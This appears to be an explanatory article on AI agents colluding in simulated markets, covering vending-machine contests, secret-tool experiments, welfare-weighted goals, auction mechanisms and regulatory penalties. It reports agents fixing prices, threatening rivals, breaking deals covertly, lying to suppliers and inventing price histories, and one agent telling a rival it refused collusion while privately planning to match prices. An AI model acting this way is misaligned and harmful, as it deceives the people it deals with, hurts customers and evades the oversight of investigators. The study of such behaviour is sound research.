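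When sellers couldn't message other sellers, some made deals with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed with a buyer to ask $40 while the buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, $52. The low ask and high bid put both at the front of the queue, and they gained at the expense of the traders they shut out.

### A year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, runs a longer contest called Vending-Bench Arena. Several models each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and each tries to finish with as much money as possible. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

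Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organised a cartel that included every competitor. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, it persuaded three other models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" But Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also sent these competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

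Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026). In one case it accepted a proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors who broke agreements, warning one that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" for a price war. Most of the pricing agents that couldn't exchange messages did not enforce agreements this way. However, Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, partly because it kept charging far more than its competitors for a Coke even after sales had stopped.

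In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel in the five runs but came last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join them, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Because five runs are few, Andon Labs also tested the two Claude models in a separate business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but it also tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its emails.

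An agent can also refuse to join a cartel and still follow its prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 privately planned to match its competitors' prices while telling a rival by email that it wouldn't enter any agreement to fix them, so an investigator who read only the emails would have seen a refusal.

### Agreements made to be broken

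In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

A calculation shows why an agent might propose a price floor that it intends to break. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and split evenly between the machines if prices are equal.

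| One agent's price | Rivals' price | Its bottles per day | Its daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | $2.15 | 30 | $19.50 |
| $2.14 | $2.15 | 90 | $57.60 |
| $2.14 | $2.14 | 30 | $19.20 |
| $1.59 | $1.60 | 90 | $8.10 |

If rivals were already charging $1.60, an agent would earn only $8.10 a day by undercutting them. Persuading them to charge $2.15 first makes undercutting seven times as profitable. If the rivals then only match the lower price, the agent earns just 30 cents a day less than if it had kept the agreement, so it has a reason to cheat again. The rivals could make cheating unprofitable by selling at cost for two days, because the agent would lose $39 of cartel profit after gaining $38.10.

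Opus 5 followed Sol's price cut, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it to the simulation's management. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5. Management never intervened in any dispute.

By Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one case, Opus 5 broke a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. In another, it offered a truce in the price war while planning to keep undercutting on the most profitable products. Opus 5 rejected one price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Yet it had also suggested that each agent sell different products, which can violate the same law.

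Sol finished this Arena round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agent that broke the most agreements therefore didn't win, although one round isn't enough to show whether breaking them helped or hurt it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's total as $11,182, but that figure comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a separate test in which each model runs a machine without AI competitors.

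By contrast, none of the three new models colluded in four games in the most recent round, in September (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

GPT-6 Sol finished the September games with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three ended with more than any of July's colluders, but they were different models from July's, so we can't attribute the difference to their refusal to collude. All three still deceived suppliers, and Opus 5.5 invented a history of lower prices by multiplying what it had paid by about 0.79.

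GPT-5.5 refused every cartel, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one and broke it, and GPT-6 Sol formed none, so these rounds don't form a trend. All three models had the same goal of owner profit, so that goal alone can't explain why some models collude and others don't.

### What would a joint-profit goal remove?

Each Arena agent was trying to increase its own balance, and none of these rounds gave the agents a shared balance. We can still work out which parts of their behaviour depended on having separate goals.

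As in the duopoly, agents that maximised joint profit would not want to undercut each other, so neither Sol's one-cent cut nor Opus 4.8's threats would make sense. An agent would also have no reason to send a rival to an expensive supplier, because the rival's extra costs would reduce their joint profit.

The high prices would remain under a joint-profit goal. Customers in the July round benefited when agents broke their agreements and undercut each other, and that goal would remove this protection. It also wouldn't stop agents from lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, since the owners gain from both.

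Agents that maximize joint profit would still find messages useful. In the duopoly, a single message proposing that each produce 22.5 units would stop them from both switching between 15 and 30 at the same time.

In the metals market, shared goals might have made the sellers less stubborn, because each seller would care about the others' lost sales as well as its own. The group that sold about 43 lots earned less than the one that sold about 79, so sellers seeking joint profit would have had a reason to accept lower prices if the buyers kept refusing. But if the buyers would eventually give in, the same sellers would do best by holding out for nearly $100 a lot.

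### Would agents accept an unfair advantage?

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a ready-made way to collude, whereas the vending agents had to think of it themselves. The study used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also keep a shared river clean so that more apples grow.

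An agent could accept or refuse a secret tool to share with one partner. One of the two tools was a private message channel, and the other gave both partners strategic hints, such as to never challenge each other. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. When the description still said the tool was private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16%.

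Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1 became less willing to accept either tool. The other eight models that had accepted almost every offer continued to do so. For most models, the stated goal mattered less than the description of the tool. But the game still had points, and the models may have assumed they were supposed to win them.

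One unwilling partner could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time they were offered, but 97% of the time it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's proposals led to an alliance.

The researchers let four small models keep playing with access to the tools. With the private channel, partners in Liar's Bar challenged the previous player 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The fall in challenges suggests that they mostly kept these promises, unlike the agents in July's vending round. However, these models were much less capable than the vending agents and may not have looked for profitable ways to betray their partners.

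### Does it matter that the models know it's a simulation?

It isn't wrong to form a cartel in a board game, and the same may be true for a model that knows its customers don't exist. Some models appear to reason this way. Opus 4.8 wrote that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" and then coordinated prices. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

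But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, which suggests it thought some conduct mattered even in a simulation. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement, which it described as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

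Knowing about the simulation could also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain. Opus 5.5 might have refused thirty times for similar reasons. The models' knowledge that they were in a test is therefore as much a reason to discount September's good behaviour as July's cartels.

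Apparent permission seemed to matter to some models in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, but not to most. The standard offer said that the secret communication tool came from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the tool fell from 100% to 52%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 100% to zero. The other eight models that had accepted it still did so at least 96% of the time.

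The trading experiments drew less attention to being artificial. Agrawal and colleagues told their agents they were trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the chat-channel simulation used professional jargon and described a new exchange. Agents in both experiments tried to fix prices, though they may still have suspected a test, since neither market looked much like a real one.

Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, argues that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. A pricing agent in a real shop receives its prices, emails and sales figures as text, just as it would in a simulation. If it colludes only when it thinks the market is simulated, it will still collude against real customers whenever it mistakes their market for a simulation. Andon Labs could test how much this belief affects collusion by running the same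 contest with and without clues that it is a simulation, then comparing how often the agents form cartels.

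## Would a goal of maximising everyone's wealth prevent market rigging?

Agents that maximise joint profit charge high prices because buyers' losses don't count in their objective. The obvious remedy is to count them. Suppose the two agents in the duopoly coordinate to maximise

joint profit + θ × consumer surplus = (90 − Q) × Q + θ × ½ × Q²

where Q is total output and θ, the consumer weight, is the value they put on a dollar of consumer surplus. An extra unit changes joint profit by 90 − 2Q and adds Q to consumer surplus. The agents therefore stop expanding when 90 − 2Q + θQ = 0, which means

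Q = 90/(2 − θ)

If coordinated agents give buyers' gains a weight of 0, they sell 45 units, as a cartel would. With a weight of 1, they sell 90 units at a price equal to cost. With a weight of 0.5, they sell 60 units at a price of 40, the same as two selfish competitors, so buyers do no better than they would under ordinary competition. With any lower weight, buyers do worse.

### Caring about buyers without coordinating

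The same concern for consumers has a much larger effect if the sellers remain rivals. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2017) studies firms that each maximise their own profit plus θ × consumer surplus and ignore other firms' profits. By its formula, two such agents in the duopoly sell 180/(3 − 2θ) units in total, up to a maximum of 100 units, where the price reaches zero.

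| Consumer weight | Coordinated agents: units | Price | Rival agents: units | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 72 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Coordinated agents need a weight 0.5 higher than rivals do to reach the same price. But rivals with a high weight cut the price too far. Each ignores what a lower price costs the other owner, so they end up giving the product away, and the owners together lose 1,000. An agent meant to maximise everyone's wealth must therefore count the rival's profit too, even though this ends the competition between them.

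Ohnishi models firms that can have both weights at once. In the duopoly, if both agents have a rival weight of w and a consumer weight of θ, each sells 90/(3 + w − 2θ) units, so buyers do at least as well as under ordinary competition only if θ is at least half of w.

That threshold is more lenient than those in other markets. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, the demand formula implies that coordinated agents must give consumers a weight of about 0.89 to match the competitive price of 1.473. With a weight of 0.5, they would charge about 1.77, almost two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. Where sellers of identical products compete on price, competition already brings the price down to cost, so coordinated agents do worse for buyers at any weight below 1.

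Competing owners might give consumers some weight for selfish reasons, because it works like a sales bonus and leads the rival to produce less. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's solution implies that each owner in the duopoly would choose a weight of about 0.22. The price would fall to about 30 and each owner would earn about 693 instead of 900, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the poorest countries and rewarded it for sales volume instead of profit. Rivals copied the strategy and competition became fiercer.

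This selfish reason disappears once the sellers coordinate. A monopolist has no rival to discourage, so it gains nothing from giving weight to consumers' interests unless a competitor might enter the market. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm also warn that lower profits can drive firms out of the market, and give an example in which total welfare rises in the long run but consumers are worse off.

### Do agents with moral training charge less?

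*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* offers some evidence from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both trained on solved examples of simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to balance its own payoff against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Pairs of agents then set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, using prompts adapted from Fish and colleagues.

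| Agents | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the extra training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Trained on self-interest | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Trained on moral preferences | 1.64 | 1.44 |

With the profit prompt, the moral agents still charged well above the competitive price. Calculated from the demand formula, consumer surplus was about 21% lower than under competition, compared with about 45% lower for the untrained model. The moral agents charged less than the untrained model, but agents trained on self-interest showed more than half of the same price drop, so the moral goal can't explain all of it.

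It's also unclear why moral training lowered prices. The researchers regard the price of 1.44, slightly below the competitive level, as consistent with Kantian preferences, but Kantian reasoning that considers only the sellers leads to the cartel price. The training examples contained two players and no customers, so the model may have learned a looser idea of good behaviour. With only three runs per condition, the experiment suggests that training can weaken collusion, but it doesn't test a goal of total surplus.

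### Agents can't see what buyers would have paid

A developer who wants agents to maximise total surplus has to reward them for buyers' gains, which the agents can't observe. Suppose an agent charges 10 and sells 90 units. In the duopoly's market, those buyers gain 4,050. If each of the 90 units were worth exactly 20 to its buyer, the gain would be only 900, yet the sales records would be identical. The agent can tell the two markets apart only by charging more. At a price of 30, it would sell 70 units in the duopoly's market and none in the other.

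*Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2024) models a policymaker who meets one person at a time, sets a tax on a purchase and sees only whether the person buys. Welfare is tax revenue plus a weighted consumer surplus. To work out the surplus at one tax rate, the policymaker must know how many people would still buy at every higher rate, and so must sometimes try rates that are clearly bad.

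Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure an algorithm's performance by its regret, the welfare lost compared with always using the best single rate. Over T people, the regret of the best possible algorithm grows in proportion to T^(2/3) in the hardest cases. For a learner that chooses from a finite list and can see its reward, it grows in proportion to T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, regret after a million people would be 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If the consumer weight is zero, the problem becomes monopoly pricing, which they rank as easier to learn than maximising welfare when consumers count.

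The gap closes if people's valuations follow a stable pattern and welfare is a concave function of the price, meaning it curves towards a single peak. The duopoly meets the second condition, so an agent could search for the best price there without much waste.

An agent with a consumer weight of exactly 1 has an even easier task. Total surplus is highest when the price equals the cost of one more unit, so an agent that knows its costs can set that price without knowing what buyers would have paid. *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that adjusts prices using only buyers' purchases. With n goods and m buyers arriving in random order, its shortfall from the best possible welfare grows only with √(mn).

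Valuations matter again when the agent decides whether to offer a product at all. If serving the market costs a further 3,000, offering the product is worthwhile when buyers gain 4,050 but not when they gain 900, and an agent that charges 10 can't tell which of these they gain.

Rewarding something easier to observe instead, such as wealth valued at market prices, would again give the agents a reason to form a cartel. In a discussion of unemployment benefits, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues similarly warn that an algorithm that maximised employment, which is easy to measure, might do so by making unemployed people as miserable as possible.

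Profits are a poor guide to consumer surplus too. In Lee's market with four Gemini sellers, the sellers earned less on average than a full cartel would, but buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Consumer surplus averaged −0.19 on a scale where 0 is the cartel outcome and 1 is the competitive outcome. This happened because prices stayed at 3 in four runs, which hurt both sellers and buyers.

### Taking money without destroying any

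Even an agent that measured total surplus perfectly might help to rig a market. Suppose two agents bid for an item worth 10 to owner A and 8 to owner B, and the winner pays the loser's bid. If both agents bid what the item is worth to their owners, A wins and pays 8. If B's agent bids zero instead, A wins and pays nothing. This moves 8 from the seller to A, but A gets the item in both cases, so total surplus is 10 either way. An agent that maximises total surplus therefore has no reason to refuse the scheme. The refineries' agents made a similar transfer when they drove the permit price to zero.

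As with the informed traders, any weight below 1 on the other side's money would make rigging the better choice.

A developer could instead favour outsiders by giving them a weight above 1. But in the duopoly, coordinated agents with a consumer weight of 1.1 would produce 90/(2 − 1.1) = 100 units and give them away. The owners would lose 1,000, and total surplus would fall from 4,050 to 4,000. A separate rule against taking money from outsiders might work better, but then that rule, rather than the goal of total wealth, would protect them.

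### When the cartel's price is the right one

A total-wealth maximiser will deliberately restrict supply if the product harms people who neither buy nor sell it. Suppose each unit in the duopoly causes pollution that costs the neighbours 45.

| Outcome | Units | Surplus of owners and buyers | Harm to neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at cost | 90 | 4,050 | 4,050 | 0 |
| Ordinary competition | 60 | 3,600 | 2,700 | 900 |
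| Cartel | 45 | 3,037.5 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |

The cartel's output now maximises total wealth, so agents with that goal would charge 55. An investigator who looked only at prices could not distinguish them from a perfect cartel.

The restriction is justified here, but that doesn't mean the owners should keep the proceeds. A tax of 22.5 per unit would lead ordinary competitors to sell the same 45 units. Joint profit would then be 1,012.5 instead of 2,025, and the other 1,012.5 would go to the public.

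Firms can also use such arguments as an excuse. *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) models a regulator that may let firms collude so that they can afford cleaner production. Collusion is justified only if competing firms couldn't cover the cost and the environmental gain exceeds the loss from higher prices. The price should also be no higher than needed to cover the cost. The regulator should be more reluctant to grant the exemption when firms are more likely to abuse it. An owner who says that an agent raised prices for everyone's benefit deserves the same scrutiny.

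A broader goal doesn't always reduce pollution either. Lambertini and Tampieri, in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, model a firm that counts both consumer surplus and its own share of pollution. Concern for the environment lowers the firm's output, while concern for consumers raises it. In a large enough market, the second effect outweighs the first, and the firm produces more than its profit-seeking competitors.

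### Moving money to whoever invests it better

A goal that includes future wealth gives agents another reason to take money from buyers. Suppose, for illustration, that owners earn 8% a year on their savings and buyers earn 3%. After 20 years, $100 grows to $466 for an owner and $181 for a buyer. An agent maximising everyone's total wealth 20 years from now would therefore have reason to move the $100 from the buyer to the owner, because doing so adds $285 to the total.

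This could even justify the duopoly's cartel, which gives the owners 225 and costs the buyers 787.5. If we treat all of that surplus as money people would have saved, the owners' gain outgrows the buyers' loss after about 26 years, so an agent would form the cartel if its horizon were longer than that and reject it otherwise.

The owners could instead borrow the money. If they paid the buyer 5% a year, they would owe $265 after 20 years and keep $201 for themselves. Total wealth would still be $466, but both sides would be better off than without the loan. Maximising total wealth therefore doesn't require extraction when people can lend easily to whoever has the best investments.

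The reply fails when lenders can't be confident of getting their money back. An owner with a good project but no collateral may be unable to borrow, and then taking the money could make total wealth grow faster. The reply also fails when the buyers would have spent the $100 on food or rent rather than lent it at 5%. An agent that looks only at wealth in 20 years counts that spending as a loss, although meeting such needs is much of what wealth is for.

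Even when the owners can borrow the money, an agent maximising total wealth has no reason to prefer borrowing it to taking it. The total is $466 either way, and if a loan costs anything to arrange, taking the money leaves a higher total. A decent agent wouldn't need to take the money if the owners can borrow, but a total-wealth maximiser might take it anyway.

Moving money to the owners who earn 8% also would not necessarily make society richer. Their higher return might be compensation for risk, or they might earn it by overcharging someone else.

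### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Instead of giving agents a broader goal, a market's designer can change what they pay. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, does this in three steps:

1. Each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to its owner.
2. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent pays the loss that its participation imposes on the others, which is the most they could have had without it minus what they get with it.

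The simplest case is the auction for the item worth 10 to A and 8 to B. A wins the item and pays 8, because B would have won it and gained 8 if A had not taken part. B pays nothing, because B's presence takes nothing from A.

Neither agent can gain by lying on its own. If A's agent bids 20, A still pays 8, and if it bids 7, A loses an item that would have brought a gain of 2. If B's agent bids 11, B wins but pays 10 for something worth 8. In general,

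owner's gain = total value to everyone − the most the others could have had without this owner

An agent can't affect the last term, so it can increase its owner's gain only by increasing the total. Even an entirely selfish agent then makes the choices that maximise total surplus. It also has a reason to reveal its owner's valuation, which solves the problem of unobservable surplus. Ng and colleagues propose VCG payments for learning agents so that each agent pays exactly for the harm it does to others.

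In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom explain why organisers hardly ever use the Vickrey auction to sell several items at once. One reason is that it can raise very little money. It may even need a subsidy when it handles both buyers and sellers, as Vickrey himself pointed out. Another reason is that bidders can defeat it by coordinating.

### How coordinated bidders defeat the mechanism

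If B's agent bids zero in the two-bidder auction, A wins and pays nothing, because the mechanism charges A only for B's loss, which it calculates from B's bid. This agreement is unusually stable because A's agent can still bid 10, so B could win only by bidding more than 10 and overpaying. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, A would have to bid low to benefit from the agreement. If it bid 1, B's agent could bid 2 and gain 6. *Bidder collusion* (2006) finds more generally that a cartel unable to control its members' bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

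The duopoly's sellers could do something similar. If both honestly reported a cost of 10 per unit, the mechanism would set the price at 10 and neither owner would earn a profit, because either could serve the whole market alone. Suppose instead that B's agent claims a cost of 100. The mechanism then treats A as indispensable and credits A with 4,950, the full value of the 90 units to buyers. The buyers still pay only 900, so the organiser must provide the other 4,050, which the two owners can share. Output stays efficient, and an agent that maximised total surplus would again be indifferent.

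Ausubel and Milgrom show that coordinated bidders can also destroy value. In their example, a government sells two radio licences. Bidder 1 would pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for one alone. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both licences and pays $1 billion, the total value that the others lose by not winning.

If bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion instead, they win, because their bids total $4 billion. Bidder 2 pays the value the others could have had without bidder 2, minus the value they get when bidder 2 takes part, both measured by their bids. Both amounts are $2 billion, so bidder 2 pays nothing, and the same is true of bidder 3. They gain $0.5 billion each, the government loses $1 billion, and the licences produce $1 billion of value instead of $2 billion.

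Selfish agents might hesitate to try this. If bidder 2 bids $2 billion and bidder 3 bids honestly, both still win, but bidder 2 pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. Each therefore depends on the other to exaggerate. Agents that maximise joint profit would have no such conflict, since exaggerating together gains them $1 billion. Agents that maximise total surplus would refuse, because the scheme halves the value of the licences to their winners.

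An organiser can't identify the scheme from the price alone. If bidders 2 and 3 really valued a licence at $2 billion each, honest bids would produce the same result, and both would pay nothing.

The scheme depends on bidder 1 wanting the licences only as a pair. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for either licence by itself, losing bidders could no longer profit by exaggerating their bids together. The simpler trick, in which B bids zero, would still work.

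An owner can also carry out the licence scheme alone. Suppose one bidder values each licence at $0.5 billion and enters the auction under two names, each bidding $2 billion for one licence. It wins both and pays nothing. Software agents could make this easy, because an owner can run many copies of an agent. The organiser would therefore have to verify who owns each one.

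## What restrains colluding agents other than their goal?

Charging agents for the harm they cause can restrain them without changing their goal. Some restraints also arise without anyone designing them. Selfish agents can keep prices high only if each cares about future profit and expects its rival to notice cheating, so differences in patience or information should weaken a cartel.

The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* shows how much information matters. In the duopoly, suppose seller A cheats and seller B notices with probability ρ. If B notices, both compete from then on. If not, the cartel continues. Cheating doesn't pay if

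126.5625 ≤ ρ × 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

If B always notices cheating, a discount factor (δ) of 0.53 is enough to deter A. The required δ rises to 0.69 if B notices half the time, and to 0.92 if B notices one time in ten. A seller therefore has the most reason to cheat when its rival is poorly informed.

### Do differences between agents protect buyers?

The researchers tested these ideas in Calvano and colleagues' market, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a factor of 0. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

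| Agents | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but one can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

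Differences in patience and information lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. In theory, one short-sighted seller should be enough to end a cartel enforced by grim trigger. Yet in the run described in detail, the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60 against a rival at 1.65. Under the demand formula, it would have earned more that period by charging 1.55.

The result for unequal information is closer to the theory. In a typical run, the agent without price data stayed at 1.60, and its better-informed rival learned to undercut it at 1.55.

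The language model and the Q-learner never settled on similar prices, so the researchers conclude that the two couldn't sustain coordination. But a lack of coordination doesn't guarantee a competitive price. The last two rows show only the lower of the two final prices in each run, and in the last row that price is still 8% above the competitive price.

With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, differences between agents protected buyers even less. Over five runs of each pairing, the average price was 2.31 with two patient agents, 2.00 with a patient and a short-sighted agent, and 2.09 with two agents that had unequal data. The differences again lowered prices, but all three averages were above the cartel price of 1.92.

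### Why did three sellers charge more than two?

Adding sellers usually makes a cartel harder to sustain. In this study, however, patient agents' markup over the competitive price rose from 22% with two agents to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. The researchers don't explain the rise.

These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers. The benchmarks from the demand formula vary with the number of sellers, and the table uses them to recalculate the collusion index.

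| Sellers | Competitive price | Cartel price | Price charged | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

The cartel price rises with the number of sellers because each new seller adds a different product, which makes buyers less likely to leave without buying. That can explain part of the jump from 1.80 to 2.00. The rest may have little to do with strategy, because 2.00 is a round number. Tran and Yu's trained models also settled on 2.00, in a two-seller market where the cartel price was lower.

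The correction matters more with five sellers. They compete more than two do, but their price of 1.51 is still about 15% above the right competitive benchmark, not 3%. That price, too, is only the lowest price at the end of each run.

These obstacles would barely restrain agents that maximise joint profit, because those agents don't rely on threats. Five such agents in the duopoly's market would still aim to sell 45 units in total.

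### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Regulators could also intervene directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, from September 2026, compares three interventions in the same market. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents received either Fish and colleagues' profit prompt or their undercutting prompt. Each combination of prompt and intervention had seven runs of 300 periods.

| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Index | Price, undercutting prompt | Index |
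|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| New seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

The warning to agents was that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It more than halved the index for agents with the profit prompt, but prices still ended above the competitive level in six of their seven runs.

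The expected-damages intervention changed the agents' profits instead. Each period, a program subtracted

penalty = chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The overcharge is the amount by which a seller's price exceeds the competitive price, multiplied by the units it sells. Older overcharges count for less. The chance of detection starts at 2% and increases when prices rise or stay more than a fifth of the way towards the cartel price. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula.

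This penalty would make a full cartel unprofitable. In Fish and colleagues' units, two sellers that held the cartel price would each earn 33.7 per period and eventually pay about 16.3 of that in penalties, leaving 17.4. That is less than the 22.3 they would each earn by competing. But if both charged about 1.65, they would each keep about 26.9 after penalties. Agents maximizing joint profit that worked out the formula would still collude, but at a lower price.

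An agent that maximised everyone's wealth might ignore fines for collusion. If its total includes the money the government collects, a fine transfers wealth without reducing the total.

The third intervention added a seller that picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Adding this seller in itself lowers the competitive price for the other two to 1.39, so the table measures their index from that benchmark, and they charged even less than that. This intervention reduced prices most, but the new seller had to serve real demand, which would be an expensive way to regulate a market. The ranking of the three interventions is tentative because it is based on only seven runs and one model.

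### Fining agents that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system of penalties. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make. The study used six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 90 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, nobody intervened. In the second, the prompt included a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms could earn credits by returning to competition.

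The researchers rated collusion as severe when each firm specialised in one product, or one firm dominated a product, far more than would be expected under competition. Without intervention, 50% of runs showed severe collusion. The written ban reduced that share only to 44.4%, while monitoring and fines reduced it to 5.6%.

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain its effect by the condition that, to deter collusion, the chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the profit from colluding. In the duopoly, the cartel brings each owner an extra 112.5 per period, so a regulator that detects collusion in one period out of four must fine each owner at least 450 each time.

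However, firms can specialise without raising prices. The experiment copies a market from Lin and colleagues in which each firm makes a different product more cheaply. With that market's costs and demand, each competing firm would sell about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, at a price of 63.3. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 and 5 units instead. The researchers would rate that split as severe, but it raises the supply of each product to 85 units and lowers the price to 57.5.

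A program that checked only concentration and specialisation would also miss a cartel in which the duopoly's sellers each cut output from 30 units to 22.5, because their market shares would stay equal. Total profit fell by 16% under monitoring, but the fines may account for part of that. The study is good evidence that penalties change what agents do, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit.

The written ban's effect also varied widely between experiments. It made GPT-5 Mini divide the market more, raising its average score from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. In the fragility study, an instruction to avoid collusion made two patient agents on the same model charge 1.04, barely above cost. By the demand formula, their owners earned only about a tenth of the competitive profit at that price, so few owners would add the instruction voluntarily.

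The pairings also give reason to doubt that using different models restrains collusion. Without intervention, firms running on different companies' models scored 3.2 on average, compared with 3.0 for firms sharing a model.

### What does competition law look for?

Under American law, competitors face real penalties for collusion only if they had an agreement, and high prices alone don't prove one. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, explains that plaintiffs in federal court must generally plead facts that exclude the possibility of independent action.

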